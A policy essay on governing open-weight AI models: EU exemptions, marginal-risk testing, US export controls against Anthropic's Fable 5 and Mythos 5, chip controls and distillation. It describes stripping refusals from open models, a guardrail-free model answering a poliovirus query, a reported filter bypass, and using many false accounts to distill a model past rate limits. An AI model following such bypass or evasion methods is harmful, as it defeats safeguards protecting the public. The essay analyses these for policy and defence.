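Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If they later find that the model is unusually good at helping with break-ins, they can post a corrected version, but anyone who wants the old behaviour will keep the original file.

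Publishing a model's weights makes testing before release much harder. A company that hosts its model can retest it whenever better tools appear, but a company that publishes the weights has to predict what other people will be able to do with the model for years. For example, a model that completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks at release might complete 45% two years later with better software around it, even though the weights haven't changed.

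Refusals offer little protection in the meantime. People can sometimes remove them within minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI prompted a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed for how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not whether the answer would have worked.

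Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard. In a 2025 experiment called Deep Ignorance, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed dangerous biology. Fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such biology text did not restore the missing knowledge. The models could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so filtering does little against an attacker who already has the right documents.

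### What openness gives in return

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter in favour of open weights. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) summarizes the letter's argument that open models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and can contribute to security. The signatories wanted targeted measures against genuine risks instead of sweeping restrictions.

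Prices illustrate the argument about competition. Any company with enough servers can host an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer of a closed model competes only with sellers of other models.

Open weights help research because a downloaded model stays the same. A company may replace a hosted model, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that were run on it. Much safety research also needs the weights themselves. For example, outsiders could not have run the Deep Ignorance experiment through a chat window.

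Not all of these benefits require the newest model. A hospital may be able to summarize patient notes well with last year's model, but a security team defending a network against criminals who have the latest tools probably needs a newer one. Delaying open release therefore hurts some users much more than others, which is easy to miss when both sides talk about openness in general.

### The EU exemption and where it ends

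The AI Act relieves providers of free and open-source general-purpose models of some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Qualifying open model, no systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
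| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety duties under Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

The exemption lets openness substitute for some documentation. A company that can download a model and read about its architecture has less need for private documentation from the developer. But the weights don't show which books and articles the developer used for training, so the duties that protect authors still apply.

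To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. It doesn't have to publish the training data. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement from users above a certain size. A qualifying licence may require people to credit the developer or to share modified versions on similar terms. The Commission also allows narrow, proportionate limits on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights.

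DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything and so qualifies under the guidelines. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. That clause affects only a few very large firms, but it disqualifies the licence for everyone. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and so counts as a general-purpose model. Meta would have the full set of ordinary duties for it, while a competitor that released a similar model under the MIT licence would have only two of them.

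The provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model itself, for example by charging for downloads or requiring people to buy a support contract before they can use the model. It can still sell optional support or a better version alongside the free one.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk because, according to Recital 104, a model's transparency isn't a sufficient reason to excuse its provider from the Act. This is sound, since publishing a model's architecture doesn't stop anyone from using the model to attack a hospital. But the provider's duties increase abruptly. If an open model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, its provider only has to write a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, whereas at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP it has to meet every duty in the table unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception.

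Recital 112 adds that early notification is especially valuable for models that a developer plans to release openly, because compliance is harder to secure after release. The notification rule described earlier can apply before training starts, which gives the AI Office a chance to raise objections while they can still change the outcome.

### What the Code asks of a provider who can't watch

The Code of Practice doesn't forbid open release of top-tier models. It calls for signatories to choose safeguards that suit their release strategy and withstand attack. Fine-tuning attacks are one of its examples, so the provider of an open model can't rely on the model refusing harmful requests.

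Under the risk tiers that each company defines for itself, the same model can therefore be acceptable on the company's servers but unacceptable as a download. The company in the earlier example considered its safeguards good enough for tier 2, which covers models that find new software flaws with an expert's guidance. If those safeguards are filters and account checks, they would not apply to downloaded copies. The company would have to show that a tier 2 model is acceptably safe without them, or publish only tier 1 models.

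Signatories must also monitor their models after release. A company that hosts its model can study its own records, but the provider of an open model has to rely on the Code's other suggestions: collecting feedback, offering rewards for reported flaws, and watching code repositories, malware collections and public forums for signs of misuse. To find serious incidents, a provider can follow police reports, the press and research papers. These methods catch widespread misuse that people discuss in public, but they will probably miss a small group that runs the model offline and keeps quiet about it.

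When a provider finds a problem, it can warn the public, stop distributing the weights and ask the large hosts to switch to a corrected version. This protects ordinary users, most of whom would rather have the safer model.

### A Chinese model on a European server

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion = 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory posts the weights on a public repository under the MIT licence and doesn't exclude the EU. A firm in Lyon downloads the model, hosts it on its own servers, and sells access.

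The laboratory is the provider, even though it charges nothing and has no office in Europe. It should have notified the Commission, and it must meet every duty in the right-hand column of the table, including appointing a representative. Its best chance of avoiding these duties is to argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, which is plausible for a model of this size in late 2026.

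The Lyon firm has far fewer duties. Hosting an unchanged copy doesn't make it the model's provider, because another company has already placed the model on the market. If the firm adds a chat interface, it becomes the provider of a system and must make sure users know they are dealing with AI. It would take on top-tier duties for the model if it fine-tuned the model with more than a third of the original training compute (4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP), which few hosts would do.

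If the laboratory clearly excludes the EU in its terms, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe becomes the model's provider instead. The firm would have to document training it never saw and assess systemic risks with a fraction of the laboratory's staff, so a sensible firm would probably choose another model.

If the laboratory ignores its duties, the AI Office can demand documents, and the Lyon firm can file a complaint as a company that builds on the model. The Office can also download the public weights and test the model without anyone's cooperation, which makes an open model easier to supervise in this respect than a closed one.

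Sanctions are harder to enforce. The AI Office can fine the laboratory, with a maximum of at least €15 million, but it would need China's help to collect the money from a company with no European assets. It can also order the laboratory to withdraw the model. The laboratory could delete its own upload, but the order binds only the provider, not the Lyon firm, which has its own copy. National authorities could act against the firm's chatbot if it presented a risk. Together these powers could remove a model from ordinary commerce in Europe, which would reduce harm from honest users' reliance on it, but they wouldn't stop a criminal with a copy from using it.

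### The marginal-risk test

Whether a particular release is worth preventing depends on what people can already do without it. The marginal-risk test therefore compares two situations:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it doesn't.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, set out a procedure for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst first names a specific threat, then works out how large it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then gives evidence of what open models add to the threat, assesses how easily people can defend against that addition, and states the assumptions behind the result. The paper applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them.

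A US team built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002, so a chatbot's answer to Yoon's poliovirus question is not in itself evidence of added risk. A proper test would measure how much further novices with the model get than novices with only a search engine and textbooks.

The US government adopted this approach in July 2024. Biden had requested a report on models with widely available weights in Executive Order 14110, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote it. NTIA compared open models with closed ones and with other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the weights then available or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B a week earlier, so the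 conclusion applies to models far weaker than today's.

OpenAI ran one of the more thorough pre-release tests on its gpt-oss models, which it published in August 2025. Because users can remove the safeguards from open models, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and it was only slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI was judging its own release, but outsiders could repeat the work once the weights were published.

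The main objection to the test is that small steps add up. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1%, and each new release raises it by a fifth. The first release adds 0.2 percentage points, which looks negligible. After ten releases the chance is 6.2%, although no single release added much more than one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available, because earlier models were released on the same argument.

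California's definition of catastrophic risk rules out this argument for information that a model provides, because a developer can't point to what other foundation models already reveal. A regulator could also fix the comparison at a certain date, so that the tenth release is judged on the whole 5.2-point increase. That would be unfair to the tenth developer in one sense, because refusing its release would leave the chance at about 5.2%, not bring it back to 1%. The marginal test is the right way to judge one release by a developer who can't influence the others. The total matters more for a government that can set rules for many developers, but only to the extent that it can regulate the other developers.

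### The American dispute

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models, most of which come from China. It cites an official British estimate that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by only four to seven months. Hedlin wants the United States to treat safer open-weight models as a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China.

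The Trump administration had considered the opposite course, trying to ban or limit open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026), a Techdirt blogger critical of the idea. The industry letter was a response, and OpenAI and Google signed it within days of its publication. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, had not signed by late July, though it said it opposed a ban. Masnick argues that the conditions Anthropic favoured would remove what makes such models useful.

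*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) discusses the practical problems a ban on open weights would raise, including whether a government could implement one and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A US law could stop American companies from publishing weights, but to stop Americans from using Chinese weights, the government would have to police downloads of files that people can copy, rename and share privately.

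Federal policy currently leans towards openness. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the voluntary review of frontier models exempts US companies' open-weight models. This exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because banks and utilities most need time to patch their systems before a model's release when nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

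Open models can be tested with their safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did. This is a better answer to the usual objection, that testing an open model is pointless because attackers will strip its safeguards, than a reply published in Tech Policy Press. That reply was that people can also weaken closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that the chance of someone removing a safeguard is a poor reason never to install one. The reply is right about testing, but it understates the difference between open and closed models. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training examples and close the account.

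#### Would the SAFE AI Act end open release?

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their draft text on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The main descriptions of the bill do not support the claim that it would end open release. Neither the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors' November announcement lists a ban on publishing weights. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and promises due process.

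The bill's general powers could still prevent open release of the strongest models. A government safety standard that required developers to monitor users, or to be able to shut a model down, would rule out open weights even if it didn't mention them. A standard that limited what a model could do once its safeguards were removed would allow open release of every model below the limit.

The bill's liability for models' unintended actions would also discourage open release. A company that hosts its model can respond to an accident and prevent the next one, but an open developer could face claims over thousands of copies that it can't correct, some of them altered by strangers. Few companies would openly release a capable agent unless the liability ended when someone else substantially modified the model.

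An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, so its requirement for a federal evaluation before deployment would clearly cover published weights. The bill would treat publication like any other release rather than prohibit it.

Open-source developers have also had some success in changing bills. Slater recounts that in recent California debates, they identified rules written for companies that control how their products are distributed, and got those rules changed while keeping the safety aims. This work takes lawyers and engineers who have time to follow legislation, and many volunteer projects don't have them.

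#### Promoting American weights

Another bill in Congress would promote the adoption of US open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This could change which models companies choose, but it would do little about misuse, because a model's country of origin doesn't matter to criminals.

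The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes requiring them, in return for this protection, to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan a product around. It also cites government tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into ignoring their safety rules.

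The independent evaluation is the proposal's best feature, since it would happen before the weights are released, which can't be undone. But the release schedule would put pressure on the evaluators. If a laboratory had to release a model in June and the evaluators found a problem in May, the laboratory could lose its legal protection despite acting in good faith, unless the law allowed for delays. The released models would also have to be good enough to attract users away from Qwen and DeepSeek. If they were also better at dangerous tasks, they would add to the risk, so laboratories would need to make them more useful without making them more dangerous. That may be possible in biology, by filtering the training data, but it is much harder in programming.

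### China's own policy

The American argument for matching Chinese releases depends on China continuing to allow them. Chinese policy in 2025 favoured openness. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council called for support for open-source communities. A national safety framework published the next month listed the misuse of open models as a risk but didn't restrict their publication. The registration rules described earlier apply to services offered to the public in China, so a laboratory that only posts weights online arguably falls outside them.

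Chinese open weights were still widely available in September 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington with AI safety on the agenda. Any restrictions Beijing had adopted by then had not ended open releases. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes the growing popularity of these models as a sign that safeguards controlled by developers have limits. Some companies do withhold individual models, however. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but did not release those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

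The Chinese government could act quickly if it decided to stop allowing open releases. In August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's US business, the government added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence. Adding model weights to the list would leave existing copies in circulation, but it would slow the growth in the capabilities of openly available models. American and European developers would also find it harder to justify a release by pointing to an equally capable Chinese model.

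## Restricting access through staged release and export law

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide who uses the model and can change that decision later. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a way of deploying AI in which people use a model without ever receiving a copy. The aim is to prevent general access to dangerous abilities while keeping safe ones available. The developer has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from getting around those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the developer hosts the model. A hosted chatbot might, for example, help with biology homework but block questions about making a virus more infectious.

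Staged release means giving progressively larger groups access to a model and checking for problems at each stage before moving on. It can end with open weights, as when OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, between February and November 2019. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights throughout. A company can combine the two by giving hosted access first to a few customers and later to many, as Anthropic did in 2026 with models that were unusually good at hacking.

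### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not plan to make it generally available. The company judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside organizations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

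Anthropic chose these organizations itself, and no law required it to hold the model back or governed its choice. The partners were to use the model for defence, such as searching their own code and open-source code for flaws or staging attacks on their own systems, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, a bank that had the model read 10 million tokens of code and write a million tokens of findings would pay $375, so selection limited access much more than price did.

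On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. Their common criterion, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In October it moved the existing partners into a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

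The criterion is sensible, but it favours large organizations. A water company with 20,000 customers would not qualify, although the same criminals could attack it. It would benefit only if one of its software suppliers were a partner, and many of the organizations added in June were such suppliers.

Each additional partner also gives intruders another possible route to the model. If every partner had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The intruder could use the model but would not get its weights, and Anthropic could close the account.

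A government may object to a company's choice of partners. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider.

### How export law can apply to a model

Export law lets the US government restrict access without waiting for Congress. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses.

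| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States | A company copies controlled source code from a server in Texas to one in Germany |
| Reexport | Sending the item on from one foreign country to another | The German office forwards the code to Brazil |
| Release | Revealing controlled technology or source code to someone | An engineer studies a controlled blueprint; a visitor who glimpses the machine may have learned nothing that counts |
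| Deemed export | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A Californian chip firm shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, which counts as an export to India |
| "Is informed" letter | A notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions | In August 2022, Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China |

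An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing public rules. In Nvidia's case, the rules came two months later.

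Export law could cover an AI model's weights, its outputs, or any access to the running model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the clearest fit because they are the technology itself.

The AI Diffusion Rule created a new entry on the export control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that had trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations might have needed a licence to put a copy in a foreign data centre, but using the model on a server in Texas to answer foreign customers' questions would not have moved the weights.

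The rule exempted published weights, which, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, left most open-source AI outside export control. One reason for the exemption, according to an article in Just Security, was the intense backlash against SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Another was that a licence can do little about a file that anyone can download. Oddly, though, a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could avoid the requirement by publishing them for everyone.

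### The Commerce letter of 12 June 2026

Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. A year later it used export law much more broadly against two models, even though Trump had signed an order ten days earlier setting up a voluntary review of such models.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong filters against hacking requests and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's filters, and the government learned of their report.

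On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

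The order allowed Americans to go on using both models, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. It couldn't infer this from location, because a user in Berlin may be a US citizen and a user in Chicago may be on a student visa. Even a foreign passport wouldn't rule a user out, because permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose. A single corporate account may also have thousands of users. The order took effect immediately, so the company shut down both models for everyone that night.

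#### Was the flaw serious?

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the potential jailbreak narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

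Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All the models tested could do this too, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5.

If that is right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, who could have used one of the other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but others could repeat the test, and the government has not published contrary evidence. Officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what else the bypass might unlock, though Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos.

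Nationality was a poor basis for restricting access. A bypass works equally well for an American criminal, who could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written. Commerce used nationality because export law concerns foreigners.

The rule also affected the people best placed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But losing even a fifth of a security team during an emergency would be serious.

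#### Reopening by list, then for everyone

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organizations named in an annex to a second letter, and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. The government now chose the partners instead of Anthropic, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

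OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a small group of partners, after a request from the government. No export order was reported. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan lists three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

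- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. When it blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead.

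Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Such cooperation is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, but a company whose products Commerce has already shut down once is less free to refuse. The withdrawal left Anthropic with something close to a conditional licence, whose conditions also apply to models it hasn't built yet.

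Other developers cannot tell from this episode what would prompt a similar letter. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the criteria, the test results, and an explanation of whether other models had the same abilities. They also asked who in the administration would decide when to restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the underlying problem is the lack of a standard process and of proportionate remedies.

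Export law allows a more orderly approach. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and use an existing temporary category on the control list. The same threshold would then apply to every developer.

### Is a hosted model's reply a "release"?

For Lutnick's letter to be lawful as it applied to ordinary users, three premises have to hold:

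1. The model is an item that the export regulations cover.
2. A user who gets a reply from the model has received that item.
3. The provisions that Commerce cited allow a licence requirement for all foreigners everywhere.

The first premise is uncertain. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter doesn't identify which items Anthropic's models are required for. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Anthropic might rely on an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. That defence is hard to reconcile with the company's best argument on the second premise, which is that users never receive the model.

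The second premise is the weakest. A user sends a prompt and gets back text, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry relies on and that were still on the agency's website in June.

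The House seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026, it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power, though legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

#### The argument from distillation

Commerce would likely reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that laboratories such as DeepSeek do this with its models. On this view, access amounts to release because a determined user can extract what the developer is trying to protect.

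Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can slowly and laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The possibility of such extraction therefore doesn't turn access into a release, and by this reasoning it would be strange to treat distillation differently.

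The comparison is imperfect because distillation can be cheap, as the $600 Alpaca project showed, and has become a standard way to build models. The exclusion of object code also applies only to deemed exports, so it is most useful for foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export. For a user in Paris, the better argument is that the developer has sent a reply abroad and kept the model.

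Even if the distillation argument is right, it could support Commerce in limiting large-scale querying, but not in banning every foreign user. A laboratory that collects 100 billion tokens of a model's answers may gain a useful part of the model's ability, but an accountant who asks about a spreadsheet formula doesn't.

#### Outputs as technology

Rozenshtein offers a different theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. If export controls cover a hacking tool, the information necessary to develop it may count as controlled technology. A reply explaining how to build the tool would then be an export when it reached a foreign user, and the user would undeniably have received it. Another article in Just Security describes applying export controls to outputs as a largely unaddressed challenge.

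This is the government's most promising theory, but it supports a narrower order than the one in Lutnick's letter, which didn't mention individual outputs. It would justify requiring Anthropic to block certain answers, which Fable's filters already tried to do. A ban on all access would make sense only if the filters were too weak to rely on, which the two sides disputed.

The third premise also has problems. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users and uses linked to a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, so it does not obviously support a licence requirement for a Canadian dentist. The other, section 4817 of the 2018 Act, is broader and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But the four members of Congress questioned whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public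 notice process that the section requires.

Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute for export law. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, so they depend less on the idea of a release. But the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Part of the letter has a stronger legal basis. Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights have access to the technology itself, so if the weights are a controlled item, Commerce could probably require a licence for those who are foreign nationals.

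#### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop the government enforcing it. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that the models' outputs are informational materials.

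A week later, Commerce withdrew the order. No court appears to have ruled since. A court could dismiss the case as moot because there is no order left to vacate. Legion could answer that federal courts sometimes continue to hear a case when the defendant remains free to repeat what it did, and Lutnick expressly reserved that freedom. Until a court decides, Commerce can send a similar letter to another developer, which would have to choose between obeying at once and risking criminal penalties to test the law.

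### Chips and rented computing

Controls on chips have a firmer legal basis, because a chip is a physical item that crosses a border. They limit the spread of models indirectly, by making it harder to train a rival model or to serve one to many users. In the October 2023 version of its rules, BIS scored chips with the formula

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

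The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A data-centre chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's score. Multiplying speed by bit length stops a manufacturer from getting under the limit by quoting the chip's speed on longer numbers, which it processes more slowly.

The US government can loosen such a rule as easily as tighten it. The H200 chip has the same score as the H100 and more memory. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that the US government approved limited exports of the H200 to China, and that the Chinese government then discouraged its own laboratories from buying it, to build demand for Chinese chips.

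A foreign company that can't buy chips can try to rent them, and the chips never leave the data centre. In January 2024, Commerce proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. It never finalised the proposal. BIS returned to the problem in November 2026 with its rule on remote access to chips.

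Identity checks are more practical for cloud providers than they were for Anthropic in June. A provider that rents out thousands of chips for a month has only a few such customers and can take a week to look into each one. But the customer may be a new company in Singapore with genuine papers and an owner in another country. To be useful, a check has to establish who controls the customer and what the computing is for.

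### Measures against distillation

Distillation requires many answers from a model, so a developer can look for heavy use. Collecting the 100 billion tokens in the earlier example at $125 per million would cost $12.5 million, about six times as much as training the student. The same number of tokens from a model priced at a hundredth as much would cost $125,000. If the developer limited each account to 5 million tokens a day, a laboratory with 1,000 false accounts could finish in 20 days, but a laboratory with only ten accounts would need more than five years. Customer checks therefore help more against distillation than against a single dangerous question, which requires only one account.

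Contracts are the main legal tool for stopping customers from training competing models on a developer's model outputs. Leading developers forbid this in their terms and can sue violators or close their accounts. These remedies do little against a laboratory in another country that used false names and has already collected the outputs.

The Entity List is BIS's register of foreign organizations that can't receive controlled US items without a licence. In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list to protect investment in American frontier models. Listing would mainly be a punishment. A listed laboratory would need a licence for US chips and software, but if a hosted model's reply isn't an export, the listing alone wouldn't stop an American company's model from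 answering the laboratory's questions. If Commerce's reading of "release" is correct, those answers would need a licence too. The legal question from June therefore matters for distillation as well as for shutdowns.

### After publication

Once a developer has published a model's weights, export law can no longer keep them from anyone. Khawam argues that controls can still work at that point, "but only at the right chokepoints". R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* takes the stricter view that export controls can function only where the chokepoints are physical, because officials enforce them by tracking inventories with serial numbers. Model weights have no serial numbers, and copying them removes nothing from an inventory.

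Computing power is the most suitable chokepoint for restricting access, because anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Controls on chips and rented computing can limit how widely a foreign company offers the model, how many copies it runs on a problem at once, and how much further it trains the model. They can't stop a small group from running the model on one rented server.

Officials could also restrict weights before publication, while they are still a single closed file. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send that file abroad if the model had crossed the compute line. But the rule exempted published weights, so it gave officials no power over the decision to publish. Closing that gap would require a power over publication itself, which Commerce has never claimed for model weights and which would raise free-speech objections in court. That power would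 also not cover Chinese weights. Uren reports that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions, which could cover those weights before release.

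## Whether to contain powerful models or adapt to their spread

Controls on chips and data centres can slow the spread of a dangerous capability, but they can't recall published model weights. Governments can try harder to limit who has such capabilities (containment), or they can prepare for a world in which many people have them (adaptation). Most writers on the subject want some of both but disagree about the mix.

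### The argument for containment

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI models will make it much easier to cause mass harm.
2. Enough people would use them that way.
3. Defences won't keep pace.
4. Governments and companies can limit the spread of these models at an acceptable cost.
5. They should therefore do so.

Anderljung and colleagues support a mild form of containment. They see open release as an important public good in general, but think developers may need to hold back potentially dangerous frontier models until it is demonstrably possible to deploy them safely. They compare this to security researchers who keep quiet about a software flaw until the company has had time to fix it. They also want society to become harder to attack, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences.

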